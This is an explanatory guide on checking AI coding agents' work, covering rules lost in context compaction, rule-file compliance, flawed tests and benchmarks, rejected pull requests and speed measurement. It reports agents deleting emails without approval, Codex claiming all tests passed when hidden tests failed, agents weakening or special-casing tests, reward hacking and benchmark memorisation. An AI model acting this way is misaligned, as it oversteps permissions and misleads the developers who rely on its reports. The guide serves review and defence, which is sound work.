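Tang and colleagues attribute 4.30% of episodes to lost context, but the true share may be higher. A log shows that the agent broke an instruction, but not always what was still in its context window at the time. Some of the instructions that an agent "clearly received" may have dropped out of the window before the agent broke them.

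Instructions usually disappear through compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary and typically begins when a session has filled 90% to 95% of the context window. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, Codex reinserts its initial context after compaction. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, is the only agent in the comparison that has the model check whether the summary has lost anything critical.

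*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what summaries leave out. In one test, an agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: it could not copy the original, use the internet, or build on the original instead of writing its own version. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The goal survived, and the agent could recover its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

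Task scores barely changed when the software compacted earlier, and therefore more often, for the two models with large context windows that compacted often enough to tell. An agent can thus lose a rule and still produce a working program, so developers can't rely on test results or benchmark scores to reveal the loss.

Salle and colleagues also examined real sessions from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. In the slow export page example, the summary would probably keep the request for speed but could easily drop the ban on changing the schema.

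An agent that loses a rule may not break it, since it may have no reason to do what the rule forbids. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often a lost rule leads to a violation. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", and it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

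The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent made unapproved deletions in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was gone (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13, which is still about one in eight.

Across their wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such side instructions on average. Current coding agents may do better, because most of the models that wrote the summaries were small or openly downloadable. Many of the long conversations were also artificial, made by joining unrelated chats. But in a separate test on real coding sessions, no summarizer kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Length made a large difference, and in one set of sessions the summaries kept about 90% of the instructions when the text was a tenth as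 long.

Long sessions can also go wrong when no earlier text has been lost. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents receive a series of requests for the same program. In 57.0% of failures, and in over 80% of those in later rounds, the agent could solve the failed round when it started from a correct version of the program. Most failures therefore came from the agents' own earlier mistakes, which a larger context window would not have removed. Starting again from the last good version may work better than repeated corrections.

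A new session begins without the previous conversation, unless the tool has stored some of it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on what agents retain, describes coding agents that lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' data, after a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Forgetting could explain the difference, but a difficult project or a demanding developer would produce the same pattern.

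### Whether rule files help

A rule file should prevent much of this, because the agent reads it at the start of every session. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks with several rounds of instructions, compliance with rules from repository files declined much less over the rounds than compliance with rules from the chat. That is a good reason to put lasting rules in a file, though it doesn't mean that agents reliably obey them.

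Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often coding agents followed instructions in real projects. They collected instructions from 621 versions of rule files and had a language model write a checking program for each instruction whose effect should be visible in the code. They ran these programs on the agents' commits. For the 2,053 instructions that applied to at least one commit, average compliance was 59.8%. Agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the rest some of the time.

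Some of the split comes from the method. Half the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and about a quarter applied to just one, which can only give a result of 0% or 100%. But the split persisted among instructions that applied to at least five commits. A more serious problem is that a researcher examined a sample of 94 checking programs and found that only 71.3% were right. A common mistake was to treat an example in the rule file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. Such a program may fail every commit, so the 37.3% is probably too high. Other errors have the opposite effect, because many of the programs count a commit as compliant when they find nothing to check.

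Voria and colleagues also had to leave out instructions such as "run the linter" (a tool that checks code style), because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. A reviewer can check whether the agent followed such instructions only by reading the session log.

Controlled experiments avoid most of these difficulties. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a simple rule to begin every new or changed function with a specified comment. The main model, Sonnet 4.6, complied in 60% to 68% of functions, whereas no function had the comment when the rule was absent. Compliance did not detectably change when McMillan varied the configuration file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from the top to the bottom, or added a second file that contradicted it.

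The task affected compliance far more than the arrangement of the rule file did. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a single button and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70% compliance would be at about 57% after ten more functions. The exact rate is uncertain because McMillan noticed the decline only while analyzing the data, and its shape varied between tasks. A newer model, Opus 4.7, complied in about 82% of functions, but the newer version of Claude Code it ran in may have contributed. If an agent keeps ignoring its rule file, giving it smaller tasks is more likely to help than rearranging the file.

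Agents can obey a rule file without producing better code. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points, and files written by a model lowered it by 2 points, but both differences could be chance. The model-written files also made the work about 23% more expensive. The agents did follow the files. For example, they used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Rule files seem useful for stating conventions that an agent could not guess, and much less useful for describing the project in general.

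A bad rule can make an assistant's code much worse. In October 2026, Dhuri (*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*) tested four agents on small programs with and without a 278-word rule file. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Two of the rules clashed: one required the agent to do exactly what the task specified, and the other required it to add idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognize a repeated request. The tasks didn't call for these keys. Codex added the requirement anyway, while the other agents kept to the task. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex then reported the task complete with all tests passing, although it failed more than half of the hidden tests. The passing tests were ones it had written itself, so the report was misleading about the task. Dhuri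 had not planned the clash, and the 11 steps come from only four programs, so the result is more a warning about contradictory rules than a measurement of Codex.

McMillan's contradictory file had no such effect, perhaps because the contradiction concerned only a comment. Nobody can predict which of two conflicting rules an agent will follow, so the safest course is to remove one. Rules also go out of date as a project changes. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), which compares rule files with the code they describe, cites research that found the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as a ban on reorganizing unrelated code. Summaries also tend to drop prohibitions that a developer gives only in the chat, so these should go into the file first.

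### When the tool is at fault

Sometimes the model never received the instruction. The version of Claude Code that McMillan used for most sessions read a file named CLAUDE.md at the start but did not read AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md referred to it. If a team kept all its rules in AGENTS.md without such a reference, the agent would have missed them all, even with a better model.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, studied 3,864 user-reported bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that the developers had closed by December 12, 2025. The most common causes were errors in connections to other services (21.4%) and in configuration (15.9%). The model's behavior caused 10.0%, including 145 bugs (3.8% of all the bugs) in which it did not follow an explicit instruction.

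Faults in how the tools tracked sessions were more common, with 253 reports. In 99 of them the tool failed to save or restore a session, in 38 compaction removed critical information, and in 18 the conversation history was lost. To the developer, all of these can look like the model failing to follow instructions.

Tools can also cause false reports. Zhang, Dai and colleagues found 151 reports of status messages that did not match what had happened. They found that many apparent failures came from earlier commands whose errors the tool had hidden. If the model never receives the error message, it will probably describe the command as successful.

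These numbers may understate how often models are to blame, because people report a bug when it stops their work but often put up with a poor answer or correct it themselves. The researchers also didn't count an occasional misunderstanding by the model as a bug. This is why instruction failures can be 3.8% of these reports while constraint violations are 38.33% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' sessions. The researchers inferred causes from the reports without reproducing the bugs, and the tools have had a year of updates since.

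A quick way to tell whether the tool or the model is at fault is to ask the agent, in the session where it broke the rule, to list the rules that apply. If the rule is missing from the list, the tool probably never loaded it or has dropped it. If the rule is listed, the model is the more likely cause. The agent should answer without reopening the rule file, because rereading it would produce a complete list in either case.

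### The checks

The reviewer should list the constraints from the request and the rule file before reading the code or the agent's report. Each constraint then needs evidence that the agent did not write. For the export page, the list might look like this:

| Instruction | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Do not change the schema | Scripts in the change that alter the database, and the schema of the live database before and after |
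| Use the existing function for sending data in batches | Calls to that function, and any new function that does the same job |
| Add no new packages | The project's list of packages |
| Run all the tests | The test log, including the number of tests that ran |
| Ask before touching customer data | The commands in the session log |

The first row needs two checks because an agent with database access can change the schema directly, without the change appearing in the code. If the request didn't say whether an index counts as a schema change, a new index is a misunderstanding to clear up rather than a violation.

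Next, the reviewer should look at the list of changed files in version control. Speeding up an export page doesn't obviously require changes to the login code, the payment settings or the rule file itself. An unexpected change may be justified, for instance if a shared function needed a repair, but the agent or the developer should be able to explain it. The reviewer should also check deleted files and changed tests, even when the rest of the list seems reasonable. In a long change, the code that the agent wrote last needs closer review because of the decline that McMillan found.

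Rules that must last belong in the rule file, and the developer should repeat the important ones after each compaction and at the start of any risky step. Software can also repeat them. Wang and colleagues built a program that stores such instructions separately and adds them to every summary, and more than 90% of the instructions then survived. Breaking the work into shorter sessions also helps, because a session that never fills the context window doesn't need compaction.

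None of this is enough for irreversible commands, such as deleting data, rewriting a project's history or replacing a live service. For those, the software should wait for a person's approval, whatever the rule file contains. Dhuri placed a filter between the agents and a test service to block forbidden requests. With the filter, agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 runs, and the filter stopped every one. Without it, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a setup mistake, Dhuri could not test whether the rule file alone would have prevented them.

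Approval helps only if the person reads what they are approving. Terraform can list the resources it will delete before deleting them. In the case of the lost accounts, a line in that list about replacing the user pool should have been reason enough to refuse. An agent working on the login page also doesn't need credentials that let it delete the accounts, and without those credentials the same mistake would have ended in an error message.

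## Checking whether the code works: what tests show and miss

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A program that passes every test may still fail on other inputs. A coding agent often chooses both the inputs and the expected results itself, so passing those tests may prove very little.

### Three passing tests and a wrong function

Suppose the agent working on the slow export page overlooks the project's existing function for sending data in batches and writes its own:

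```python
def split_into_batches(rows, size):
    batches = []
    for i in range(len(rows) // size):
        batches.append(rows[i * size:(i + 1) * size])
    return batches
```

The agent adds three tests, all with a batch size of 10. They check that 20 rows give two batches, 30 rows give three, and an empty list gives none. All three pass. Then a customer with 25 rows requests an export. The double slash divides and drops the remainder, so the function makes two batches and the file is missing the last five rows. No error appears, and the file looks complete.

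With a more realistic batch size of 1,000, a customer with 1,999 orders would lose 999 of them, and every customer with fewer than 1,000 would get an empty file. The tests missed this because 20 and 30 are both multiples of 10. They ran every line of the function, so a tool that measures coverage (the share of lines that the tests execute) would report 100%. Coverage helps find code that has no tests, but it doesn't measure whether the tests try the right inputs.

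### How tests let errors through

A fourth test with 25 rows would not have helped if the agent had found the expected result by running its own function. The agent would have recorded two batches as correct, and the test would then have failed if anyone fixed the bug. The agent can also misread the request. If it reads 03/04/2026 as March 4, it will write a test that expects March 4, and the test will pass even though the customer in London meant April 3. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex's own tests also passed because they contained the same mistake as the code.

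An agent can also change the test instead of repairing the program, which may be the quicker way to a pass. A reviewer can recognize most of these changes:

| What the agent does | What the changed files show |
|---|---|
| Changes the expected result | A test that required 25 exported rows now requires 20 |
| Loosens the comparison | A test that compared the whole file now checks only that the file exists |
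| Stops the test from running | A marker that skips the test, or a deleted test file |
| Special-cases the test | The program checks for the test's exact input and returns a ready-made answer |
| Replaces the part under test | A stand-in for the export function that always succeeds |

Some of these changes can be legitimate. If the developer asked for a new file format, the old expected result has to change. Using a stand-in for an outside payment service is also normal practice. The reviewer has to check whether the developer's request explains the change.

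Error handling can also hide failures. Suppose an agent writes an export function that catches every error and returns the rows collected so far. If the database connection drops halfway through, the customer gets half a file. A test that checks only whether the page responds will still pass, and monitoring that counts crashes won't detect the problem. GitClear and GitKraken found that such code has become more common, so a reviewer should search for it in every change.

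AI companies still test their models for such shortcuts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report on the model's abilities and risks, including its sections on reward hacking during training and on impossible tasks. Reward hacking means earning credit for a task without achieving its purpose. Tasks that cannot be completed honestly are useful for detecting it, because a model can pass them only by taking a shortcut. But the rate of reward hacking on such tasks would be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

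A team can block most of the ways an agent could pass tests without writing correct code. If the team hides some tests from the agent, the agent can't special-case them. If the software restores the original test files before the final run, any changes the agent made to weaken them have no effect. Neither measure stops an agent from hiding errors inside the program.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

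Hidden tests can be wrong too, as many were in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a developer's report of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. The model's change must then pass hidden tests, mostly taken from the pull request that solved the problem.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems, one that makes scores too low and one that makes them too high. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

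Tests can reject correct code. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a pull request that had fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

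The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task but failed these because of their unstated requirements would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% left little room for real progress.

Scores were also too high because the models had been trained on some of the answers. The tasks and their solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning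 showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. Many have the same faults as before, but some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%.

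A benchmark score is therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant would get a team's own requests right. It may still help to rank models when the gap is large, but a difference of two or three points means very little on a test with this many faults.

### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Even when a patch (a set of changes to existing code) passes its tests and works, maintainers may not want to merge it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

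Maintainers would have merged only a third to a half of the models' patches that passed the automatic tests. But when METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' results by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would count as having 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the passing patches were still not good enough, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests.

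Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not solve the reported problem, although they had passed the tests. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor in the study, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at their main purpose. Most of the later improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

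METR helped the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they might otherwise have required, but each model had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The problems were small, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and suggests that better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so half is probably too pessimistic for the models of late 2026.

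METR found that the opposite error, tests rejecting valid code, was much less common. When maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid solution for only one of 27 problems. Differences in sampling may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI chose tasks that a model had repeatedly failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, and METR checked only a few patches from three projects.

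### How FrontierCode 2.0 grades changes

Cognition, the company behind Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects that they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, largely keeps the grading method that Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had described in June:

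| What the benchmark checks | How |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code is tidy | The project's own build, style and other automatic checks |
| The agent's tests are meaningful | The tests must fail on the old code |
| The change stays within its task | Limits on which files and how many lines it may alter |
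| The code is well designed | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written criteria |

The maintainer marks some criteria as blocking, meaning that failing one would stop the merge. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

Version 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter criteria, and puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer. If the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both. In the export example, the agent would correct the lost rows in both the spreadsheet export and the PDF export that uses the same calculation. Tests written only from the request would not check the PDF export.

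At launch, the top three models were Claude Opus 5.5 with 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. They had been within seven points of one another on the previous version, so the stricter criteria revealed differences that the easier tasks had hidden. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

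The 49.1% is a score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. The share that clears every blocking criterion is at least as high, because a change can clear them all and still lose points on minor ones. If such changes earned 80% of the points on average, about 61% of all the changes would have cleared every blocking criterion. The other 39% would have a fault that the maintainer considers serious enough to refuse the change.

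Some blocking criteria are debatable. Lu and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to replace all warning messages in a program with calls to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so no ordinary test could detect the difference, but the change failed a blocking criterion. The maintainer had a good reason for the criterion, because if somebody later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of this one will go there. That matters for a program that a team will maintain for ten years, but a team that needs a script for one afternoon can ignore it.

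The benchmark also has limits as evidence. Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private, which prevents models from training on them but makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels its page on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues describe their main accuracy figure in two ways, once as 81% fewer wrong solutions accepted than in SWE-bench Pro and once as 81% fewer grading errors of either kind than in other leading benchmarks.

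Code can still be wrong after a maintainer approves it. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Cognition's reviews often found unusual cases that the merged code handled badly, and one automated review found a vulnerability in the merged code.

### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Many rejections in real projects have nothing to do with the code, so they are not necessarily better evidence than a benchmark. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), drawn from AIDev, the same collection that Kraishan used. In 38%, nobody had engaged with the change before it was closed. Another 23% duplicated other work. In 17%, the change failed the project's automatic build or tests, and reviewers called the code wrong or incomplete in only about 5%.

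Technical failures account for a higher share of unmerged bug fixes. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 326 bug-fix pull requests that projects had closed without merging. In 22.1% of cases, another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18.1% and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. With build and deployment failures included, technical failures accounted for about 39%.

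Failed tests were the reason for 50 of Codex's 91 unmerged fixes but only 6 of Copilot's 148. More than half of Devin's unmerged fixes had gone inactive. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) notes that Devin can close its own inactive pull requests automatically. A low merge rate for Devin can therefore reflect a setting in the tool as well as the quality of its code.

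Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7% of 353 rejections. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of 92 rejections, attributes only 4.4% to technical reasons. These results are far apart:

| Study | Rejected pull requests by agents | Share with an identified technical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | 326, bug fixes only | 39% |
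| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% |
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | 92 | 4% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 1% (bugs or broken compatibility) |

Much of the gap probably comes from where the researchers looked. Nakashima and colleagues took their reasons from the review discussion, and 69.0% of the agents' rejected pull requests had no explanation there. If the tests failed and the maintainer closed the pull request without commenting, Nakashima and colleagues would record the reason as unknown, whereas Peralta and colleagues would count the failed tests. People's rejected pull requests lacked an explanation almost as often (62.4%).

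Bad code probably accounts for a larger share of rejections than the lower figures suggest, because a maintainer who sees hopeless code has little reason to explain what is wrong with it. Even so, an agent's rejection rate isn't a measure of its error rate. A high merge rate is just as hard to interpret, because it depends on the type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements.

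Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged changes and found that a reviewer had asked for revisions or added corrections in 15.4% of them. These often concerned missing tests, the setup of automatic checks or project conventions, and less often the main function of the code.

### The checks

The reviewer should read the changes to the tests before the changes to the program. This takes a few minutes and shows how far the test results can be trusted. Deleted tests, new skip markers and altered expected results each need an explanation in the pull request. The reviewer should also compare the number of tests that ran before and after the change, because a setup fault can skip a whole folder of tests without any warning.

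Next, the reviewer should restore the old versions of the existing test files and run them against the new code. A failure means either that the agent caused a regression or that the request changed the required behavior. This step also undoes any weakening of the tests that the reviewer missed while reading.

The code also needs tests that the agent has not seen. A person can write three or four from the request before looking at the code, and keep them outside the folders the agent can read. If no one has time, another model can write them in a new session, from the request alone. That model can't copy the first agent's mistakes from the code, though it may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The tests should check results that a user would notice, such as the number of rows in an exported file, rather than the names of internal functions. Otherwise they will reject correct solutions,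 as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

Boundary inputs find many of the errors that ordinary examples miss. For the export page with a batch size of 1,000, a reviewer could try these:

| Input | Error it may reveal |
|---|---|
| No orders | A crash, or a file without column headings |
| 1 order | An empty file, because the first batch is incomplete |
| 999, 1,000 and 1,001 orders | Lost or repeated rows at the end of a batch |
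| A customer name with a comma, a quotation mark or an accent | Shifted columns or unreadable letters |
| An order without a delivery date | An error, or a row that silently disappears |
| A database connection that fails halfway | An incomplete file that the page presents as complete |

The batch function above would fail on three of the first four nonzero order counts. The exception is 1,000, a round number that a person in a hurry might choose for a test.

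Finally, the reviewer should run each new test on the old code. If the agent has repaired the batch function, a test with 25 rows will fail on the old version and pass on the new one. A test with 20 rows will pass on both, so it can't show that the repair did anything. With a new feature, every test fails on the old code because the feature doesn't exist yet. The reviewer can instead break the new code on purpose, for instance by making it drop the last row, and run the tests again. If the tests still pass, they would not have caught the same mistake by the agent.

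## Checking speed and resource use

Code that passes every test can still be too slow to use, because the trouble often starts only when the data grows.

### How slow code arises

A slow program usually does work that it could skip. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,262 performance problems that coding agents tried to fix in open-source projects. The most common cause was repeated computation (27%), followed by redundant processing of data (17%). People probably wrote much of this slow code, so the shares may be different for code written by AI.

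Repeated computation is easy to miss because every line is correct. Suppose the export page shows each order's date in the customer's time zone, and the function that formats a date first loads the customer's settings. This is fine for a single date, but for an export of 10,000 orders, the program loads the same settings 10,000 times.

A loop inside another loop is worse, because the work grows faster than the data. Here an agent removes duplicate orders:

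```python
unique = []
for order in orders:
    if order not in unique:
        unique.append(order)
```

The code has only one visible loop, but `not in` searches the list from the beginning for every order. If there are no duplicates, n orders require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 orders and 5 billion for 100,000. At 20 nanoseconds per comparison, the smaller export takes a hundredth of a second and the larger one takes 100 seconds. A set can find an item without searching through the others, so using one would reduce the larger export to about 100,000 quick lookups.

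In the scheduling program Cal.com, the function that lists free appointments repeatedly searched through all the existing time slots, and took about six seconds with hundreds of date ranges. Devin replaced the search with a sorted list and a lookup that stops at the first match. According to its pull request, this cut the time to about 70 milliseconds.

Database code often contains a hidden loop too. Suppose a page lists 200 customers with their orders. The code fetches the customers with one query, then loops through them and runs a separate query for each customer's orders, for a total of 201 queries. Developers call this the N+1 problem. If each query takes 5 milliseconds, they take about a second in total. Two queries, one for the customers and one for all their orders, would take about 10 milliseconds.

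| Customers | One query per customer | Two queries in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 queries, 20 ms | 10 ms |
| 200 | 201 queries, 1 second | about 10 ms |
| 10,000 | 10,001 queries, 50 seconds | longer than 10 ms, because the second query returns many more rows |

In a test with three customers, the difference is 10 milliseconds, which nobody will notice. The problem is even harder to see on a developer's own computer, where the database may answer each query in a fifth of a millisecond because queries don't cross a network. There, all 201 queries take about 40 milliseconds.

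Needless access to files and networks follows the same pattern. In GitButler, a program for managing code changes, each card in a list of branches made its own two calls for the user's name and email address, so 50 branches led to 100 calls for the same two values. In CodeRabbit's comparison, the gap between AI and human code was widest for excessive reading and writing of data, though this result was based on few cases.

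A model that writes code from the files it has opened can easily make these mistakes. If the project already has a function called `get_orders(customer)`, calling it in a loop is the shortest correct solution. But the model can't tell from the function's name that it queries the database, or from the code how many customers there will be. Rua and colleagues add that models learn from code written by people, who rarely put speed first.

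Judging an assistant's work on performance involves checking how fast its new code runs, whether it can speed up existing software, and whether the speed-ups it reports are real.

### How fast new code runs

In PerfArena, published in November 2026, Rua and colleagues compared programs by 13 models in seven languages: C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript. They chose 99 LeetCode exercises because users' accepted solutions differed widely in speed. They also used ten heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a public collection for comparing programming languages. One simulates the movement of planets, and another builds and discards large tree structures.

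The researchers timed each correct program seven times on the same computer, with no other test running, and measured peak memory in a separate run. They compared two models only on programs for the same problem in the same language.

LeetCode also reports running times, but these varied too much to use. When the researchers submitted the same program five times, the slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in the worst case 8.5 times. A single timing on a shared server can therefore show a speed-up of 20% when the program has not changed.

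GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model significantly beat in speed, energy use or peak memory. On problems that both GPT-6 Astra and the model compared with it solved, the other models' programs took on average 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run on LeetCode and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the heavier programs. On LeetCode, GPT-6 Astra won only about 62% of its speed comparisons, and its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 was not significant.

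Even GPT-6 Astra, the leading model, wrote LeetCode programs that took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest correct program any of the 13 models had written for the same problem and language. For code that runs often, it may therefore be worthwhile to ask for a second version and time both.

A model's price did not reliably predict how fast its code ran. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 cost about two and a half times as much per correct LeetCode solution as GPT-6 Astra, but their code was no faster. Two cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, cost roughly a tenth as much. Their code took 1.2 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's on LeetCode but about three times as long on the heavier programs, so using a cheap model is riskier when the code does a lot of computation.

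Energy use followed running time closely, so a team that measures speed will usually learn little more by measuring energy. Peak memory barely differed between models on LeetCode, where each model won between 49% and 51% of its comparisons. The language's runtime, which every program needs, probably used most of that memory. GPT-6 Astra used the least memory on the heavier programs, but only 5 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly.

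A few of the fastest programs had skipped the work. In the tree exercise, four programs calculated the expected total with a formula and never built a tree, which made them 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest program that built one. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Python program that compiled and ran C code. Rua and colleagues found these programs by inspecting every one that was at least twice as fast as typical for its problem, and excluded them from the rankings. Reviewers should also be suspicious of speed-ups that seem too good.

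Small, self-contained problems can't show how an assistant behaves in a large project. None of these problems required a database or network connection, so they couldn't reveal whether a model would write code that sends 201 queries. The exercises and many of their fastest solutions are public, and the models have almost certainly trained on them. The rankings are also based on only one solution per model for each problem and language, all run on one computer.

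PerfArena includes no human solutions, so it does not show whether people would have written faster code. Rua and colleagues cite an estimate by two of them that known inefficient patterns are ten times as dense in AI-generated Android apps as in human-written ones. This estimate is based on patterns in the code, not measured running times.

### Whether agents can speed up existing software

To make an existing program faster, an agent must find the slow part and change it without breaking the rest. Three benchmarks test this on open-source projects: GSO (102 tasks), SWE-Perf (140) and SWE-fficiency (498). Each task starts with the code from before the project's developers sped it up, and the benchmarks compare the agent's patch with the developers' own.

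Qi and colleagues cite 2025 results in which agents solved under 5% of GSO's tasks and achieved less than 23% of the experts' speed-up on SWE-fficiency. By April 30, 2026, the best published GSO score had reached 41%, with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The 2025 figures therefore don't show what agents can do now.

The newer scores also need care. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the developers' own patches three times on each of four types of cloud computer. If the benchmarks were sound, these patches should have beaten the old code every time:

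| Benchmark | Tasks | Developers' patch faster in every run | Task valid by the benchmark's own rule in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf did worst because most of its speed-ups are tiny. The median patch changed the running time by 0.03%, while the results for a typical task varied by about 1.4 percentage points from run to run. Differences between agents on such tasks are therefore mostly due to chance.

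SWE-fficiency has steadier tasks, but its scoring gives a few failures very heavy weight. For each task, it divides the agent's speed-up by the developers' speed-up to get a ratio r, with a minimum of 0.001. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/r. An agent can get a ratio of 0.001 on a task if the developers made an operation 1,000 times faster and the agent's patch failed.

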